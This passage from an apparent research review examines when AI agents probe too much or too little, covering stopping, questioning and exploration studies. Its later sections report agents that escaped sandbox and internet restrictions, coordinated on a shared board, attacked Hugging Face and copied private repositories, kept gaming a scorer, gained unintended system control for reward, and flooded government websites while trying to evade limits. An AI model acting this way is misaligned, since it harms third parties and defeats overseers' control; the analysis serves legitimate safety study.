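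A harder test used skin conditions, which were outside the medical training set. The full method still did better than asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary transcripts both did worse than asking a fixed number. The training therefore carried over to another branch of medicine, though the interview format and the diagnosing model stayed the same. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a stopping model trained on mathematics was more accurate and used less reasoning than the comparison models.

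### Recognizing useless results and searching anyway

The stopping model in these experiments has only one task. Most agents must both judge what they have found and choose the next action, and a correct judgment may not affect the choice. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated judgment from choice by giving agents a search tool that the researchers could make fail, so that it returned text about an unrelated question. After each result, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether that result had been useful.

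When the tool failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Many of these searches were needless, since the model could already answer and the tool returned nothing useful.

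The original prompt didn't mention a limit on searches or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which may be why the agents kept searching. Adding this information made the smaller models answer, but mostly on their last permitted action. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues doubled the limit from 8 actions to 16, the answers moved to the sixteenth action and success didn't improve. These agents stopped based on how many actions they had taken, much like the model that had learned to stop when a conversation was long.

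A rule enforced by the surrounding program worked for every model. After five consecutive results that the agent itself had judged useless, the program removed every option except answering. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8% across tests with working, recovering and failed tools. Writing the same rule into the prompt worked only partly. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly accounted for the useless results without prompting, so this weakness may be smaller in stronger models.

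### Questions that can teach nothing

A question is needless if the agent can already work out the answer. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) counted such questions in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to find ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board. A partner can see the whole board but may answer only yes or no. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots.

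The researchers score each question by its expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the board. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the Captain will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes only from the partner's mistakes.

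Suppose eight boards are still possible and equally likely.

| Boards on which the answer is yes | Gain if answers are always right | Gain if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A question that divides the remaining boards evenly is the most informative. A question that has the same answer on every remaining board, like Gopher's question about the value of 6, yields no information. The study assumed a 10% error rate, so no question could yield more than 0.53 bits.

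Llama-4-Scout, a small model, gained no information from 18.5% of its questions, and GPT-4o gained none from 14.6%. At about 14 or 15 questions per game, each model wasted two or three. Llama-4-Scout once asked whether there was a ship in row A when the answer could already be deduced. Human players wasted 2.8% of their questions and GPT-5 only 0.2%, so not all language models have this fault.

To improve the questions, Grand and colleagues had each model propose up to ten at a time. They translated every question into a short program and ran it on a sample of boards that fitted the evidence so far, then asked the question with the highest expected gain. The share of zero-gain questions fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. They didn't train the models, so the improvement came entirely from this procedure.

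Better questions alone barely improved the play. Llama-4-Scout's average information gain per question almost doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but its targeting score rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. That score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots. The model was collecting information it couldn't use. When the program also chose the shots, the score reached 0.74. Expected information gain thus differs from the value of information, which depends on what the agent can do with the answer.

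The last part of the method decides whether the Captain asks or shoots. It compares the best shot's chance of a hit now with the chance expected after one more question, reduced by 5% for the delay. If the chance is 50% now and a question should raise it to 60%, the reduced figure is 57%, so the Captain asks. If the question should raise it only to 51%, the reduced figure is about 48%, so the Captain shoots. With all three parts, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.76 and it beat human players in 82% of simulated match-ups.

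The agents didn't ask fewer questions under this rule. GPT-4o asked 11.6 questions per game when the program chose its questions and shots, and 15.0 when the rule also decided when to ask. Questions didn't count as moves, so a Captain lost nothing by asking every question allowed, provided each was informative. GPT-5 and the human players stopped at about eight questions and scored lower than the full method, partly because the full method also chose better shots. In this game, removing needless questions clearly helped, but there was no clear benefit to asking fewer overall.

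Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Guess Who?*, where a player identifies a character by asking about features such as hair colour, but left out the ask-or-act rule. Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30.0% to 72.4%, and GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 90.0%. In both games, the program could generate the remaining possibilities. The researchers note that in less orderly settings, an agent might first have to learn a model of the world that can do this.

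### When someone else bears the cost

Both remedies use measurements that are rarely available in ordinary work. *CaRT* needs a known correct diagnosis and 50 attempts at it after every exchange, and the Battleship method needs a supply of possible boards. With such measurements, a designer can credit each question separately, whereas ordinary training credits every step equally. But neither method measures how much a question burdens the person who answers it. *CaRT*'s delay factor treats a quick question about age the same as a distressing one about family illness.

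In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the burden of questions on simulated users in customer-service tasks. Each question adds 1 unit of burden, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model scores both qualities. It rates a question as well worth asking only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can expect the user to know it. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher burden score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference.

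Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced this cost by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. However, agents earned much of that reward without asking anything, and the limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the reward that questions added. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by 16%.

Models differed sharply in how much they gained from their questions, and asking more did not mean gaining more. In the telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Ability at the tasks did not predict the gain either. Grok-4.3 earned the second-highest reward of the eight models without asking anything, but ranked sixth in the reward its questions added per unit of cost. Agents also asked too little in a shopping task,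 where they learned only 31.1% of the requirements users had not stated, even with no limit on questions.

Designers can account for the burden of questions in training if they know how large it is. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) describes coding models trained under a limit on how often they ask. They became more accurate while asking fewer questions, and they asked more on harder problems. The right limit depends on the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues estimate that a three-question limit suits people who would give up more than about two points of task reward, out of 100, to avoid one unit of burden. An agent can't know a new user's preference in advance.

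Including a penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond to it. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave an agent data files whose format it couldn't see, although the file names contained hints. The agent could test a feature of the format or run its code on a guess, and each test or run reduced its reward by a stated factor. Even after reinforcement learning with these penalties, the agent always ran a test before it first ran its code, including when the penalty for a test was relatively large.

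The model had also tested first before this training, so reinforcement learning kept this habit but didn't create it. When Ding and colleagues supplied estimated odds for each format, the same model began to weigh whether each test was worth running, without further training. This suggests a capability failure, since the agent could make that judgment when given the odds but couldn't work them out from the file names. Training with the odds raised the average reward by only 3.5%, from 0.259 to 0.268, so the original agent could gain little reward by changing.

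Delayed harms would be even harder to account for. Suppose a customer answers six questions, gets the right product and never comes back. A success rate measured after each question would include every benefit of asking but not the loss of the customer, so stopping labels based on it would favour asking too much. None of these studies tests such a delay. The nearest is *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which trained models with patient or impatient simulated users. Even models trained with impatient users got worse results when the conversation ended early. When the models could choose when to stop, they asked too few questions and missed useful information, whichever kind of user they had trained with.

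## Training language-model agents to explore before they act

The methods above mostly try to make agents stop probing sooner. Other researchers see the opposite fault in language-model agents, which often act on what they expect to find without checking, much as the meta-trained agents settled for a safe reward. Some researchers now reward exploration directly. This could correct the fault, but it could also teach agents to keep probing when the task is known. There is very little evidence on whether it creates this habit.

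### Ignoring an answer in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents would come across them. In software tasks, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it returns the complete solution to the task.

The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this note in 97.54% of its AppWorld attempts but called the command in only 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three models tested came across the solution file in about 80% of attempts and used it in 37% to 50%. Reading the file is a worthwhile probe because it takes one command and could solve the whole task.

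When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of discovered files it used rose from 18% to 46%. Extra reasoning would probably not have had this effect if agents had left the file alone mainly because using it looked like cheating, though that may have been the reason for some of them.

Training also affected how often the model called the solution command. It did so in 3.7% of attempts after fine-tuning on AppWorld tasks, compared with 6.3% after fine-tuning on more varied terminal tasks. The AppWorld training raised success on a single attempt from 34.5% to 44.2%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 69.0% to 65.8%. Narrow training seems to have made the model's routine more reliable while leaving it with fewer alternatives.

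In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models search games with a fixed number of queries. In one game, rewards are hidden along the branches of a tree. Some branches give high rewards early and then level off, while others start low and end much higher. The score is the best reward found, so using more queries within the limit can't lower it. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.58 out of 1. A simple rule that chose nodes at random, with a preference for those whose parent had a high reward, scored 0.94.

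In another game, a model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve. Qwen2.5-7B often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining queries close to it. An agent that keeps checking a place it already knows can therefore explore too little and probe needlessly in the same run.

### A hundred steps and no task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success. They used three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (a household), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from hidden recipes). Each agent was given no task and told to learn as much as possible within 100 steps.

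The researchers had already extracted a list of checkpoints from each simulation's data: places to visit, objects to find, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. An agent's score was the share of checkpoints it reached. The researchers then gave what each agent had learned to a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much that model's success at tasks changed.

| Exploring agent | Checkpoints found | Change in later success (points) |
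|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning on task success reduced exploration in both models trained this way. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from about 50 steps per run to about 9. In one household, a task-trained agent looked at the list of furniture and declared itself done on its first step.

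This counts against the idea that task training generally makes agents probe too much. Household tasks often require a search, since a mug could be in any cupboard, so the training indirectly rewarded looking around, yet the agents explored less afterwards. However, the test is limited because these agents had always had a goal before. An agent that stops when it has none may be responding badly to an unfamiliar instruction, and it might still search too much when it has a goal.

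The last column shows that poor exploration can make later performance worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to noisy or incomplete notes. The losses are small and don't closely follow coverage. For example, Qwen3-4B found fewer checkpoints after task training, but its notes did less harm. A small language model apparently can't always ignore a page of unhelpful notes in its prompt. The theoretical result that the value of information is never negative assumes an ideal agent, which can ignore a useless result.

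### Are the incentives to blame?

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, also conclude that agents have too little incentive to explore because they learn to finish tasks in few steps. In their benchmark, Task2Quiz, an agent completes tasks in a text adventure and then answers questions about that world. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks. It answered 63% of questions about where things were, but only 36% of questions about properties such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can discover only by trying the box.

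The study did not vary the incentives, so this is an inference from the pattern of scores. The scoring method weakens that inference. If an agent never tried the box, the question counts as unanswerable for that agent, so it isn't penalized for evidence it hasn't seen. A low score could mean that the agent tried the box and forgot the result, or that it never tried the box and guessed instead of admitting it didn't know. Neither of these errors is the same as exploring too little.

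The agents also did not need to know everything in these worlds, which included useless keys and other distractors. An agent that skips a useless key does no worse at its task, even if it later fails a question about that key. The experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence about incentives because they compared the same models before and after training on task reward.

### Rewarding coverage

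Ye and colleagues then added exploration to the training. In five of every six training runs, the agent had an ordinary task and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the sixth, it had no task, and its reward was the share of checkpoints it found. They used GRPO for both kinds of run.

The agents were tested in two ways. In direct execution, the agent received a task and started work. In Explore-then-Act, it first explored without a task, wrote a summary of what it found, and then received the task with the summary in its prompt. The table gives average success rates over the three simulations.

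| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, explores first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, explores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Agents trained on both exploration and tasks did best, even when they couldn't explore first. Exploring first added about two points to their average, but slightly lowered the average for agents trained only on tasks. The comparison doesn't penalize agents for the extra steps spent exploring.

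Too much exploration training lowered the success rate. When Ye and colleagues reversed the ratio for Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, with five exploration runs for every task, the model succeeded 79.5% of the time without exploring first, compared with 84.6% after training on tasks alone. When it explored first, its success rate fell to 73.2%.

They also changed the households by moving objects, closing containers that were normally open, and adding objects similar to the target. The task-trained agent then succeeded much less often, while the agent trained on both tasks and exploration had the smallest drop when it was allowed to explore first. Some of what an agent has learned about houses is wrong in these changed households, so it is rational to check.

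*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a second training method, EMPO². In the paper's example, an agent trained with GRPO is told to turn on a red light bulb that isn't in the room, and it keeps trying to focus on the bulb instead of looking for it elsewhere. In EMPO², the agent writes itself tips after each attempt and uses them in some later attempts. It also earns a bonus of 1/n for reaching a new state, where n is the number of similar states it has already met.

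On new versions of the ScienceWorld tasks, the average score was 75.9 with EMPO² and 33.2 with GRPO, on a scale from −100 to 100. The novelty bonus, like the bonus in the doors example, can reward a probe that the task doesn't need. Liu, Kim and colleagues report scores and success rates but not how many of the agent's actions were unnecessary, so their results don't show whether the bonus trained the agent to keep probing unnecessarily.

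### Whether the exploring stops

Ye and colleagues' exploration prompt tells the agent to run each action and observe the result instead of assuming what it does. It adds, "Do not skip exploration because something 'seems obvious'". This is sensible advice in an unfamiliar house, where a drawer may not behave as expected. But it also tells the agent to disregard its own sense that it already knows something, and the agent would need to rely on that sense to avoid needless probes.

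The prompt lets the agent finish whenever it feels exploration is complete, but the reward gives it little reason to finish early. Suppose a house has 20 checkpoints. An agent that finds 16 of them in 20 steps and stops earns a reward of 0.80. An agent that spends another 80 steps finding one more earns 0.85, so training favours continuing. Once an agent has found all 20, stopping and continuing earn the same reward.

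In one published run, the agent used 49 of its 50 steps in a bedroom and found 87% of the checkpoints. It picked up a book, then checked its inventory to confirm that it had it. Near the end, it returned to a drawer to see whether it was still as the agent had left it, opened it again, and visited the bed one last time. Some of these checks could have revealed something unexpected, and none reduced the reward, but a robot in a real bedroom would have spent time on each of them.

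Task runs put little pressure on the agent either, since success earns 1 however many steps it takes.

The exploration reward also did not include a penalty for actions that are hard to undo. The prompt includes an instruction to note which actions are reversible, but none to avoid the others. In ScienceWorld, the checkpoints include heating, mixing and melting substances, so an agent can earn reward for melting a sample, which in a real laboratory might be the only one. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for high-stakes actions, but their experiments did not include them.

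Explore-then-Act keeps most exploration in a separate phase. The agent then receives a task and a summary of its surroundings, which give it a clear signal to stop exploring. In a published kitchen example, the agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It looked around once, went straight to the right countertop, and finished in seven steps. A task-trained agent with a poor summary failed after 100 steps, having spent the last five repeating a command that could not work from where it stood.

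In the kitchen run, the closest the paper comes to a known task, the agent did not keep exploring. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate the method. Ye and colleagues report how often agents succeeded after exploring, not how much they kept exploring once they had a good summary.

The training also seems to have affected behaviour outside the exploration phase. In failed attempts at direct execution, information-seeking rose from 1.0% with task-only training to 7.5% with both kinds of training. Repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, so the extra information-seeking probably replaced less useful repetition. Excessive probing would be easier to identify in easy tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that is failing often does need more information.

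Two simple changes to the existing simulations would allow experiments that Ye and colleagues did not run. One would give a trained agent a complete and reliable description of the house along with its task, then count how often it still checked. The other would penalize probing after training. In both, the comparison would be the agent trained only on tasks. If the agent trained on both tasks and exploration checked more often, that would suggest the exploration reward was the cause. The researchers list exploration that depends on the task as future work.

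### What a share of actions can show

Measuring how much of an agent's activity goes into gathering information might help detect excessive probing. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, provide figures for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose players must work out both the rules and the goal. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud and kept 144 successful games. They also collected public records of games played by language models, and compared the purposes of actions in the successful human and model games. The successful models used a harness, software that helps with memory and planning.

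| Purpose of action | Humans | Successful model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |

The models' share of purely information-seeking actions is slightly larger, but this is weak evidence that they probe more than people do. The three human figures add up to only 84.7%, compared with 99.5% for the models. If we count only actions with one of these three purposes, the information-seeking shares are 10.7% and 12.0%. The study also didn't give the systems equal computing budgets or equally visible reasoning, and Liu, Warrier and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive only.

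Even an exact share of moves spent gathering information wouldn't measure how much of that probing was needless. Suppose two players each spend 10 of their 100 moves on probes, one trying ten unfamiliar buttons and the other pressing the same button ten times. Their shares are equal, but most of the second player's probes are needless. A player's share can also rise because it has become better at reaching goals, since it then makes fewer other moves for the same number of probes.

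The games also required probing because nobody knew the rules at the start. The human players were told to explain their thoughts in detail and not to worry about speed, and they received extra pay for extra time, so additional probes had little downside. Restricting the comparison to successful games also leaves out players who explored so much, or so little, that they never finished.

Among all actions that sought information, including those that also pursued a goal, people explored something unfamiliar without a specific hypothesis 40.6% of the time and models 10.7%. About half of the actions in each group tested a hypothesis. The models' records combined several kinds of information-seeking far more often than people's (35.5% against 0.1%), so part of the difference may come from how the study could classify them.

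The same data could support a better measure of excess testing. The researchers recorded when a player first showed an understanding of each rule, so it would be possible to count how often the player tested that rule afterwards. Some of those later tests would still be justified. In the successful model runs, the researchers found 593 cases where a model had accepted a wrong conclusion about a rule, and the models later corrected 451 of them. A model that never rechecked its conclusions would have had fewer chances to find these mistakes.

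### The case for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that language-model agents need a better kind of exploration, because trying many different things is not the same as investigating. They set four conditions for a curious agent:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes.
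- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its context.

A fifth condition applies to open-ended work such as research, where the agent must also choose what to investigate.

One example is an agent studying a new material. An agent without this kind of curiosity generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, then runs the one that would best distinguish between them, so it might need fewer experiments. On this account, more curiosity could reduce needless probing, because the agent would have no reason to run an experiment, such as asking for the value of 6, when it could already predict the result.

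The argument is strongest for research, where nobody can tell the agent at the start everything it will need to know. An agent that investigates only what its instructions mention may miss the most important question.

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss rewarding an agent for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, but they do not propose a rule for when an agent with a job to do should stop exploring. Rewarding progress removes one kind of endless probing. An agent rewarded for surprise might watch random noise forever, because it can never predict what comes next, whereas the reward for progress would disappear once its predictions stopped improving. In practice, progress is hard to estimate. In WorldLLM, one of the systems they discuss, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding progress.

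A reward for progress can still lead an agent to learn something useless. Suppose a reliable sign shows which door is right, and a box in the corner holds a coin that shows heads or tails. The coin has nothing to do with the doors. Looking in the box gives the agent one bit of information and reduces its task reward by 0.1. If the agent earns a curiosity bonus of 0.2 per bit, it gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 by looking first and 1 by going straight to the door. It will take one needless look and then stop, since it has nothing more to learn from the coin.

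Amayuelas and colleagues leave open how to weigh such a bonus against the agent's actual task. They propose a more modest test for whether an agent acts to learn. The agent passes if it prefers the more informative of two actions with similar value for the task. An agent that used curiosity only to break such ties would ignore the coin, provided that its estimate of each action's value included what it would lose by looking.

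## Agents that probed real systems in 2026

In the experiments so far, an agent that probes needlessly loses a few points or steps. But between May and July 2026, agents in training or testing probed other people's systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and several government websites. In the Hugging Face case, agents kept investigating for days after finding the answer their test required. On the government websites, agents looking up public statistics sent huge numbers of requests and made a few crude attempts to get past the sites' limits. Neither case seems to have come from customers' ordinary use of a product.

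### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

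Many agents got around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attacking agents reached parts of the company's production systems and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

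Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the stated weakness cannot yield the flag in 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

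This counts against the idea that the agents probed out of habit whatever their situation. If they had, more agents with solvable tasks should have joined the board. However, an agent that solves its task ends its run by submitting its answer, so it has less time to explore. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, so extra time could explain part of the gap.

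### What the agents still did not know

Within hours of the first message, the agents had a general way to produce the flag for any task. One agent suggested the method within an hour, and another later confirmed that the method produced the same flag that agent had extracted from its own target. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were still working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag, with no gain in score. They held back from submitting it because they thought another model would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained through anything except the stated weakness. Their instructions said they would fail if they used anything else, and some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, which sets the same condition. Their conclusion was reasonable given this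 information, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag.

The agents also had no easy way to settle the question. Submitting an answer ended the run, so an agent could not submit the flag and try something else if it failed.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the scorer will accept its flag. If it submits now, its expected score is 0.1. If three more days of investigation would raise that chance to 30%, they would add 0.2 to its expected score, with no deduction for the time or for damage to anyone else's systems. An agent that considers only its score should therefore keep investigating. If it learned that the scorer checked only the flag, the same investigation would add nothing to its expected score.

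So the agents had the correct answer but, from their own position, lacked some of what they needed to act well. OpenAI, however, wanted the test to show whether a model could use the stated weakness. Many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible. For OpenAI's purpose, it would have been useful to report this and stop, and most of the later probing was needless.

A score that depends only on the flag gives an agent no credit for reporting a broken task. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying such tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, an agent with an impossible task would have a reason to stop looking for the flag.

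### What their reasoning gave as the motive

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The model could attribute more than one motive to each agent.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
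| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

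Opportunistic exploration is the closest of these to probing for its own sake. But 97 of the 100 agents were looking for information about the scorer, so at least 41 of the 44 exploring agents were too. These counts are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the model that classified the agents was one of the two that took part in the attack.

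OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. This difference matters here because an agent studying the scorer may already have its flag, whereas one looking for a solution may not have an answer yet. But the two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues found the motives hard to separate, since agents hoped that records of other attempts would also reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI likewise writes in its summary that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag.

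Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One of the attack's main coordinators noted that another agent had already searched one collection of records and found nothing on its task. The coordinator kept searching in case there were other collections, reasoning that even records of failed attempts "could have novel exploration". It also had a large budget left and lost nothing by searching further, so even a search this vague could follow from a sensible stopping rule, though a habit of exploring would produce much the same behavior.

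### Probes that agents skipped

Some agents decided that a probe was not worth making. The agent that coordinated much of the early work inherited notes from a predecessor with the same task. When it read that the predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, it decided not to repeat the inspection.

Another agent planned to run an experiment on the scorer when it submitted its answer. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its answer in more than 20%, and it dropped the plan minutes before submitting. Its reasoning was close to the textbook calculation, which weighs a probe's expected benefit against its expected harm.

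Agents also tried not to see the flag for their own task, because they believed the scorer would disqualify anyone whose record showed it too early. They warned newcomers not to look. An agent that collected information for its own sake would have had a reason to look despite that risk.

These are three selected examples from about 1,300 transcripts, so they do not show how often agents reasoned this way. But they make it unlikely that every agent probed by reflex, or that none could tell when a probe was redundant.

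Other agents ran experiments that could not help them. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted and its run was over, so only other agents could use what that agent learned about the scorer. To run these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances. Some of these agents crashed their own runs in the process.

Such a probe is needless by the narrow definition, because its result cannot improve what the agent does next. It could still be valuable to the group, since hundreds of other agents faced the same scorer. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of revealing something that would raise the success rate of 300 agents by one percentage point each. It would gain the group 0.3 successes on average, so an agent whose own chance of success is below 30% would increase the group's expected total by giving up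 its run for the experiment. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before ending its run in this way, then agreed because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An observer who saw only that agent's actions could easily think the experiment was pointless.

The agents gave much less weight to harm outside the group. They often recognized that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and a few declined to take part. One avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had gained. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

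### What training may have taught the agents

The METR and Redwood report does not establish whether training had made probing a lasting habit, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigation's agreed scope. The researchers also could not run the internal model, since OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained the model.

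OpenAI reviewed the training records and wrote in its technical report that the models involved "increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment during training", particularly when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment broadly and discovered that it had more control over the computer than OpenAI intended. It used that control to change the time and received a positive reward.

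According to OpenAI, the rate of this kind of out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run that contributed to the internal model. Probing also became more common during reinforcement learning in the work of Zeng and colleagues, who measured a rise in tool use under a reward for correct answers alone, but in OpenAI's case it also spread to places where the developers did not want it.

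The reward in the example was flawed because it credited a result that the agent had reached by an unwanted route. But the agent lacked something it needed, and it found it by probing. A model could learn from many such tasks to look for another route whenever it gets stuck, without learning to keep looking once it has what it needs. OpenAI does not report how much probing rose on training tasks where nothing was missing, which is needed to tell whether training also taught the model to keep looking.

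In May 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, and the agent tried at length to reach them anyway. In a similar case four days later, another agent needed a protein data file that was unavailable and left a note asking other agents for it. Notes like this grew into the first of the improvised message boards. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but says broken tasks are hard to avoid entirely in training runs of this size.

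OpenAI says training reinforced the probing and that this "may have contributed" to what the internal model did in its cybersecurity tests. It does not report training a comparable model without rewards for probing, so the rise in probing and the later attack could both have come from something else, such as the model's growing ability.

Agents' behavior also depended heavily on the software and instructions they ran with. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. The test counted only compromised infrastructure, so the model may still have made many harmless but needless checks.

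### Telling doubt from habit

The best explanation for why agents kept investigating after they had the flag is that they still had doubts. They gave doubt as their reason, they had grounds for it, and further probing could have raised their score if their doubts had proved correct. Flawed rewards in training may help explain why they looked for answers in places they had no permission to enter. Neither explanation requires a leftover habit of probing, but the evidence does not rule one out.

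Rerunning the test in a sealed copy could show whether the agents probed out of doubt about the scorer or out of habit. Researchers could give every agent the correct flag and tell half of them that the scorer checks nothing else. If doubt drove the probing, the informed agents should submit at once. Some might not believe what they were told, so letting each agent submit a trial answer and see its score would be a better test. If an agent kept studying the scorer after seeing its flag earn full marks, habit would be a much better explanation than doubt, because the agent would have nothing left to find out.

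The agent that dropped its experiment had decided that its evidence for the flag was good enough. The existing transcripts could also help show how many others reached the same conclusion but kept probing. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine what agents submitted at the end. Many runs stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them, so those agents never had to decide when they had learned enough.

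One coordinator does seem to have stopped for a good reason. It pursued Hugging Face's systems in case they were connected to the program it had to break into, and it seemed to drop them once other agents found no sign of a connection. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have just run out of budget.

### Looking up public statistics

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied records from two public web services through which AI agents had sent their requests. Their report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, comes from Transluce, an organization that investigates how AI systems behave. The agents on the government websites had an ordinary research question to answer.

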